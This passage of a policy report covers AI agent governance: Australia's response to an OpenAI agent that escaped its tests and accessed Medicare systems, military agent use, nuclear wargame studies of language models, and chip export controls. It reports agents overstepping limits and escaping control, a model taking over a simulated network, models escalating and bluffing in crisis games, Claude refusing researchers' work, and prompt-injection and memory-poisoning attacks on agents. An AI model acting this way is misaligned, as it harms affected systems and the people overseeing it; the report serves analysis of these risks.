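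The Australian government's review of the breach suggests a new offence to fill this gap. A company would commit it if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has an offence of this kind for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone wanted the breach, and the argument in court would be about how well the company had isolated and monitored its agent.

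The proposal applies to developers, which suits the Medicare case because OpenAI both built the model and ran the agent. It suits ordinary use less well. When a hospital runs an agent on one company's model and another company's scaffold, the hospital sets the permissions, and the developer may be unable to see what the agent is doing. The proposal could also be hard to enforce against some foreign developers. An Australian court can fairly easily fine a foreign company that does business in Australia, but a developer with no staff or customers there could ignore the judgment.

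### What one state owes another

Whether Australia has a claim against the United States is a separate question, and the usual starting point is the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for its own organs, for bodies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority, and for private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice interprets control narrowly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it held that arming, training and paying the contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for every abuse they committed, because it had not controlled the particular operations.

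OpenAI is a private company, and there is no public evidence that any US official directed the agent or knew about it. The Medicare breach is therefore almost certainly not an act of the United States under these rules. The result would be different if a government ran the agent, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The Commission had soldiers and officials in mind, but a defence ministry whose agent broke into a foreign network could hardly escape responsibility by saying that the agent had acted against instructions. Even then, the two governments might disagree about whether reading unpublished statistics broke any rule, since international law does not clearly forbid espionage.

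A state can also be at fault for failing to restrain someone else, under the principle of due diligence. The leading case is *Corfu Channel* (1949), which began when mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said every state has an obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

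Australia would struggle to apply this duty to the Medicare breach. OpenAI says it did not know about the breach until August, and the US government could not have stopped it in June if nobody had noticed it. The harm was probably also too slight, because the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by a group of international lawyers, limits the duty in cyberspace to operations with serious adverse consequences for the other state.

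Australia and the United States also disagree about whether such a duty exists. Australia's published position is that a state should take reasonable steps to stop an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it knows of the act and is able to stop it. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general legal obligation of due diligence. UN member states have endorsed a similar norm for cyberspace, but it is voluntary.

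The United States now knows that American developers' agents sometimes escape their tests, so it would find a second breach harder to excuse, though how much harder is uncertain. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts thought that due diligence requires a state to stop a particular operation it knows about, but not to take general precautions against future ones. On that reading, the United States could leave AI testing unregulated without breaching its duty to Australia. The same would be true of China if a Chinese company's agent entered an Australian system.

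For national security, the legal gap may matter less than the risk that a victim misjudges who is behind a breach. A breach that nobody ordered can look like espionage until someone explains it. A journalist at Albanese's press conference asked whether a state was behind the Medicare breach, and by then OpenAI had notified the government. A government that found a rival's agent in its power grid during a crisis would have to decide without such a notice whether the intrusion was deliberate, and might not believe a notice if it came. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it covers only those two countries.

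### Australia's response

Albanese told Altman that the delay and the manner of the notice were unacceptable, and set up a taskforce led by his own department. On 10 November the department published the 18 recommendations of its review, all of which the government accepted, but not the findings behind them. Albanese suggested that the findings were withheld for national security reasons, according to Information Age. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

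The recommendations are worded more cautiously than many headlines were. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes Recommendation 3, under which the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that involve agents. As EconoTimes points out, this creates no duty to report and sets no start date. The new offence is likewise an option for officials to examine. Other recommendations aim to strengthen the government's own defences by making fewer systems reachable from the internet, improving basic security and training staff in AI. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans are to report by the end of 2026 on how AI changes the hazards they plan for.

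The government has announced that it intends to introduce a law in 2027 and create an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties. Companies would have to maintain safety controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, report incidents promptly, give independent assessors access and publish their safety frameworks. HeadTopics reports that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. This is sensible because the developer may be the only party that knows about a breach.

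A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the Medicare problem. If the deadline ran from the day a company discovered a breach, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia in August instead of September, but not in June or July, when it did not know about the breach. The planned duty to keep controls in place during development could address that earlier period, but only if it requires companies to monitor agents that they use internally. It would also have to cover work done outside Australia, since nobody had put the Medicare agent on the Australian market.

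Experts had identified this weakness ten months before the breach. In a survey published in August 2025 by the campaign group Australians for AI Safety, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), 80% of the experts rated the government's measures against unauthorised agent actions as inadequate. A campaign group's survey is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

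Australia used the breach to argue for international rules. On 21 September, three days before Albanese made the breach public, it joined more than 20 other countries in a call, initiated by the leaders of Finland and Norway, for control of the most advanced models. On 24 November, Foreign Minister Penny Wong presented an updated foreign policy that treats AI as a major challenge alongside the rivalry between the United States and China. UA.News names the Medicare breach as one reason for the update, but the remarks it quotes are about foreign interference, which Wong said AI makes "faster, cheaper, and more difficult to detect".

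The review also urges the government to encourage leading AI companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, and ministers believe that hosting them would give the authorities more "access and influence". The companies want concessions in return, but Australia has refused OpenAI and Anthropic the exemptions from copyright law that they sought for training models. It will have to press the companies on safety while competing with other countries for their investment.

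## Military use of agents and the risk of escalation

Governments that must defend against other people's AI agents are also buying their own. Armed forces hope agents will read intelligence, draft plans, organise supplies and protect networks faster than their staff can. Critics fear that this speed will make a crisis harder to stop.

### What armed forces use agents for

Rickli and Knappe sort military uses of agents by how soon they expect them. In April 2026, they wrote that the only uses demonstrated so far were partly autonomous cyber attacks, some experimental malware, and agents in controlled settings. They expected better decision support and automated planning within one to three years, and self-directed weapons and self-coordinating drone swarms later. Their forecast for decision support was probably too cautious, because the US military was already using agents in its war with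 Iran.

The main system in service is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that Google left the project in 2018 after employees protested, and that the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. Maven is a platform that combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and maps. It is not itself an agent, but staff can run agents inside it. Every US regional command uses it, and a March 2026 memo promised it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that it is now also used for logistics and budgeting.

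US officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). That is about one target every three minutes. Rickli and Knappe write that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, proposed hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* gives a similar account but takes it from the Washington Post. None of these sources gives how many proposals were wrong or rejected by officers.

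Logistics offers clearer examples of agents at work. For *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, Vincent (2026) interviewed the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, who said specialists on its operations floor built about 33 tools in the first two weeks of the Iran war. About half remain in use. One takes 15 seconds to summarise the previous day's movements for the commander, which used to take four or five people hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* found no independent confirmation of these figures. It also cites a separate report that the command used agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access. Some of the 33 tools may be ordinary automation rather than agents.

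Planning and targeting agents are at an earlier stage, and the announcements of the two projects described here are not evidence that either system works. In June 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched Agent Network with three regional commands. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents will scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options within seconds, but will not select or strike targets on their own. The Washington Times (2025) reported that an older project, Thunderforge, combines Scale AI's agents with Anduril's software and Microsoft's language models to simulate wargames and refine plans.

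Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a theoretical objection by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so it cannot be reliable on tasks that need more. The objection applies less to agents than to chatbots because an agent can pass a hard calculation to an ordinary program, but the agent still has to judge the result.

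*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the US Army has "mapped out" a whole cyber defence team made of agents. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a Pentagon task force leader's claim that an agent built with one Army division cut a cyber job from 100 hours to 15. The Army has also asked companies for agents that could attack enemy networks with minimal human oversight, but it is not known whether this has produced a working tool, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

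Public claims exceed actual use most for drones. Rickli and Knappe report a Chinese test in January 2026 in which one operator controlled more than 200 drones, and an American test in which a soldier oversaw three drones that struck several targets at once. They found no documented combat attack by a swarm that chose its targets and divided them among its drones by itself. Obstacles to such an attack include jammed communications, damaged sensors and the limited computing power a drone can carry. In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a later memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

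Most of this evidence is American, partly because the Pentagon publishes extensively about its plans. Rickli and Knappe say China's army is exploring teams of cooperating agents, but they could not establish how far Russia, Ukraine or Israel had progressed. The lack of public information does not mean that these countries are behind.

### Why agents might make escalation more likely

The argument that agents could turn a crisis into a war has four premises, and none requires an agent to fire a weapon.

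One premise of the argument that military agents raise the risk of escalation is that they shorten the time between an event and a decision. Rickli and Knappe put the traditional military decision cycle at 24 to 72 hours. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. This premise has the best support, but faster staff work need not mean a faster decision. If an assessment is ready on Monday instead of Wednesday, a president can spend the two days negotiating. In practice, the pressure is often to act sooner, and the Pentagon advertises Agent Network as a way to do so.

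Another premise is that opposing agents will react to each other in ways neither side planned. Suppose one country's agent detects unusual radar activity and recommends moving missile batteries. The other country's agent interprets the move as preparation for an attack and recommends a higher alert, which the first agent then reports as a new threat. Each recommendation is reasonable, but together they make both sides more afraid. Rickli and Knappe compare this with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when about a trillion dollars of value temporarily disappeared. Interacting trading programs can amplify such falls. Rickli and Knappe offer no military example, and the bombing of a city can't be reversed the way a fall in share prices can.

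People may also defer to agents. Rickli and Knappe warn that staff who rely on agents could lose the skills to take over when one fails. There is some precedent in older automated systems such as the US Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq in 2003. A Defense Science Board task force later noted that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, as writing in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. That assurance means less if the officer deciding has neither the time nor the independent information to question a recommendation.

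Finally, agents may make governments' signals harder to interpret. A government that moves a warship during a crisis usually wants to send its rival a message. If an agent might have caused an action without orders, the rival cannot be sure what the action means. A government could also blame an agent for something it did deliberately. However, experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), cited in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), suggest that automation may make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control. But reduced control also makes it harder for leaders to stop the threat from being carried out if they have misjudged the situation.

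The premise about how much people defer to agents matters most. When two agents escalate against each other, they produce bad advice, which people can reject if they examine each recommendation properly. Keeping a human in charge offers little protection if that person approves whatever an agent recommends.

### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested how five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, behaved as decision-makers for invented nations in a crisis, while another model worked out the consequences of their actions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated at first and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, though peaceful actions remained more common than escalation. Xu and colleagues (2025) found much the same with 12 newer models.

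Payne's experiment, published in February 2026, used more recent models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally a random accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected model was told.

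The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level. Each model has 14 results, including two from the game it played against itself, so 7% is one result.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or posturing | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
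| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The bottom row overstates how far GPT-5.2 chose to escalate. In both of its full nuclear wars, it had chosen a lower, though still extreme, step, which the accident rule then escalated. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war. However, GPT-5.2 was very sensitive to deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

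No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions unlikely, or that the models may have avoided them to protect their reputations. The rules may also have contributed, since every game had a winner and a losing player had little to gain by conceding.

The games also offer some evidence on whether an agent's signals would predict its actions. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but in nuclear confrontations it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. The design made bluffing possible, and human leaders bluff too, so these results do not show that agents would be harder to read than people.

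In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked simpler questions on a far larger scale. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording, put every version to eight American and Chinese models five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models chose each answer from a fixed list, which for the escalation scenarios ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

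Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, but chose threats in 8 to 22%, depending on the model. When asked each escalation question five times, models gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the questions, and on 24% they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ. The country where a model was made did not explain the results either, since the least and the most escalatory models were both Chinese.

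Both experiments tested GPT-5.2, which makes them easier to compare. The model used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games but in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Some of the gap comes from counting whole games instead of single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each of 16 independent turns would produce at least one nuclear strike in about 28% of games. The rest of the gap probably reflects the pressure that builds in a long contest between rivals. A government that tested a model only with single questions could therefore underestimate the risk of escalation.

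Neither experiment reproduces how a real command makes decisions. The models chose an action themselves, whereas a military agent would more likely draft an assessment for analysts, lawyers and officers to discuss before a leader decided. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither experiment gave its scenarios to human experts, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more restrained. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in an earlier US–China wargame, and Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly does not aim to show that models mirror human leaders or states.

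A military would also add its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change a model's behaviour. The experiments still give commanders good reason not to rely on a single answer, because the same model may recommend something quite different when asked again.

### How agents could steady a crisis

Better information can also calm a crisis. Leaders sometimes prepare for the worst because they cannot tell what the other side is doing. An agent that compared a suspicious radar reading with satellite images and records of past exercises might show within minutes that the reading was a false alarm. Rickli and Knappe think better early warning could also deter an attack by increasing the losses an attacker would face. Time saved on staff work could also go into discussion. Payne notes that the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis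 run to 43 hours.

More information does not guarantee better judgement, though. Rickli and Knappe point out that earlier technologies were also expected to make war more transparent but sometimes made it more confusing. In one of Payne's games, Claude was close to victory and had the relevant facts, but it wrongly took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

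The effect also depends on what the information is about. Proof that no missiles are on their way reassures everyone. An agent that can find a rival's hidden missile launchers may make a first strike look feasible, and the rival may then feel pressure to use its missiles before losing them. Warning and targeting can draw on the same satellite images, so other countries cannot easily tell which one a new system is for. The argument that agents reduce the risk of escalation is therefore stronger for warning and logistics than for targeting.

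### Hijacked agents

All of this assumes that an agent follows the instructions of the government that runs it. A language model receives those instructions and the documents it processes as text, and it cannot always distinguish between them. In an attack called prompt injection, an enemy hides an instruction in a web page or report, and an agent that reads it may follow the instruction. False information in an agent's stored memory can mislead it long after the attack. Rickli and Knappe also cite a study in which researchers compromised every multi-agent system they tested by exploiting the trust between agents.

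Intelligence agencies are especially exposed, because their agents have to read what adversaries write. A closed network makes it harder for a hijacked agent to send secrets out, but the agent could still leave a warning out of a summary or exaggerate a threat. MeriTalk quotes Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom as warning that an AI system with access to maintenance, supply and deployment records could work out which units will soon be unready, even if no single document contains that assessment. An enemy who controlled such an agent could obtain the analysis as well as the records.

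Operators can reduce the danger by limiting permissions, monitoring agents and requiring a person to approve important actions. These precautions reduce the speed that made agents attractive. They also require an organisation to know which agents it has. The Pentagon lets staff build their own agents, and an intelligence security official told Defense One that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

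### Who sets the limits

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested whether a developer can restrict military use of its model. In negotiations over a contract worth up to $200 million, Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on freedom to use the technology for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to cut ties with it. A month later the Pentagon was still using Claude in the war with Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

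The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, leading to deaths. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon cited Claude's refusals to help researchers at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a planned operation would breach the company's terms. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

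The government had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he called the company a risk, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

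On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2–1. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that this law concerns what a company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

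In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using them.

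Neither ruling lets a company impose limits that a military customer rejects. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, and it has announced deals with seven other technology companies. A developer can refuse to sell, or train its model to refuse certain work, but this restrains the military only if other suppliers do the same. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai adds that companies' published principles may not become verifiable constraints inside classified systems. The US military is limited mainly by law and its own rules, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons without asking Congress. Allied commanders and analysts also use Maven, so an American decision to remove a model could change their tools too.

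## Controls on chips and rented computing power

Developers train the leading models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a service that runs agents for many customers needs thousands more. The United States controlled chips before any other part of AI, mainly because they are physical goods that officials can count. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. To find out how many advanced chips went to Malaysia last year, an official can start with a few companies' sales records.

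Training a leading model takes many chips working together for months, while running an agent takes only a small share of one server for as long as the agent works. The US rules apply to chips used for either purpose, but their thresholds are much better suited to controlling training than to controlling agents.

### Controls from 2022 to early 2026

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*, this broke with earlier practice because the United States acted alone, singled out one country, and restricted essentially commercial goods several production stages away from any weapon. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had argued that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country had to keep "as large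 of a lead as possible".

Officials measure how advanced a chip is by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, does 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays the same.

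The 2022 rules covered chips based partly on how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for the Chinese market. In October 2023 Commerce replaced connection speed with performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that Commerce also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop chips reaching China through intermediaries. The new rules covered chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. In December 2024 Commerce added more controls on chipmaking and put over 140 more names on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*.

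The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to wartime rationing. Close allies would have had almost unrestricted access and arms-embargoed countries none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have had national caps measured in total processing performance (TPP). Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes how the rule also created a control on the weights of closed models, meaning models whose weights are not published. This control, numbered 4E091, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

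Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Earlier that month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and partner governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce issued warnings instead. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) summarises guidance that suppliers could need a licence to provide chips to a foreign data centre that trains models for Chinese companies, if the suppliers knew that the models would probably serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

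The administration loosened the controls in January 2026. Until then, Commerce had presumed it would refuse licences for China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. The Bureau's conditions included a cap on sales to China at 50% of the volume sold to American customers, and customer checks that cover remote access. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. By then, the US had replaced its goal of keeping as large a lead as possible with limits on the number and quality of chips China could buy.

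### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them abroad. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, and most companies thought this was legal.

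Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Even if this estimate is correct, chips inside China would still supply most of the country's AI computing power, and controls on foreign data centres cannot restrict their use.

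The best-known case is Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3, which once took over AISI's simulated company network. The White House says Moonshot trained it on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand, as the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk recounts in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation. If the White House is right, chips that China may not import helped produce a model that anyone can now use to run agents. A former OpenAI researcher has made similar claims about DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, but in a social media post, which is weaker evidence.

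Other buyers are accused of diversion, which means passing a controlled item to a user or country it was not licensed for. The Department of Justice (2026) says US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that some chips reached universities on the US blacklist. Neither source establishes how many chips have reached China illegally, since prosecutors count only the cases they find.

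The most prominent open case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the investigation, which is now criminal. The two departments confirmed this on 17 November 2026 but announced no charges against Megaspeed.

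The allegations go further than the official statement. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites an October 2025 claim that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China. It also cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed.

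Megaspeed denies any illicit transfer and says that inspections by the US and Malaysian governments and by Nvidia found no evidence of one, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has called the diversion claims "thoroughly investigated and debunked". That is hard to reconcile with a criminal investigation that is still open, though this does not show guilt. The inspections prove less than Megaspeed suggests, because they can show where the chips are that day but not who has been using them over the network.

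Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Singapore has been separately investigating Megaspeed and Huang since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. An associate of Huang faces charges in Singapore of misleading the server maker Super Micro about who was buying its equipment and where it would go. The charges do not name Megaspeed, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Megaspeed, investigată de autoritățile americane pentru posibilul transfer ilegal de cipuri Nvidia*.

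The case became a political scandal in late October 2026, when press reports described a personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and said that US intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations "entirely groundless", according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*, and Singapore said that its inquiry had nothing to do with espionage. Fedasiuk thinks the scandal made the US government much more willing to restrict rented computing power. The government imposed restrictions within three weeks.

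### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public could comment, and Commerce is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes such rules itself, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed this one. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. This matters for enforcement because the Bureau has to apply a rule that other parts of the government wanted.

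The central provision, section 744.24, is an end-use control that applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if it knows the centre provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. As in the earlier chip rules, a company is from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

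The threshold measures what those customers can use, not the size of the data centre. National Law Review converts it into hardware:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import more than twice as much, 26,900,000 TPP a year, without a licence. But that limit applied to yearly shipments, while the new rule limits the computing power that a data centre makes available.

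Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre with 5,000 B200 chips, rents 300 of them to a software company in Shenzhen, and orders more chips from a supplier in Taiwan. The 300 chips amount to 10.8 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the Shenzhen company asks for 100 more, the total rises to 14.4 million, which is above the threshold. The supplier then needs a licence under section 744.24 for any further shipment it knows is going to the data centre. The Malaysian company needs one too, even if it orders no more chips, because the rule treats the change in use as a transfer of the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them.

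The operator could not avoid the rule by splitting the work between two sites, because the rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those connected to share work as a single system. It is less clear how to count several small Chinese customers at one data centre. Some law firms describe the limit as covering all such companies together, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as covering "a" company. Morrison Foerster advises companies to raise the counting method in their comments to the government.

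The supplier in Taiwan must obtain details of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Suppliers that ship without a licence must also tell the buyer that a later change of use may need one, according to the National Law Review (2026).

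These checks have to go beyond a list of tenants. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The operator of a Malaysian data centre may know that it rents to an Indonesian software firm but have no way of knowing who the firm is training a model for. The rule makes one exception, for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops and social networks. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content, so it would not apply to an agent built on a language model.

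The rule also reinterprets the 2023 phrase "for an entity". According to the Bureau, that phrase has always covered chips in a foreign data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. Commerce now wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many had acted on earlier official advice that the Regulations did not cover computing services, and lawyers still dispute whether Commerce can regulate these services without a new law. The half-capacity test appears to apply at any size, so it could cover a small data centre far below 12,000,000 TPP.

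Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale found that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition they would be breaking. The practical threat is probably that Commerce would block their next order of chips, which would matter less to an operator that already has all the chips it needs for the next few years. According to The Tech Portal, Reuters reported shortly before the rule that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity abroad, so some operators may be in that position.

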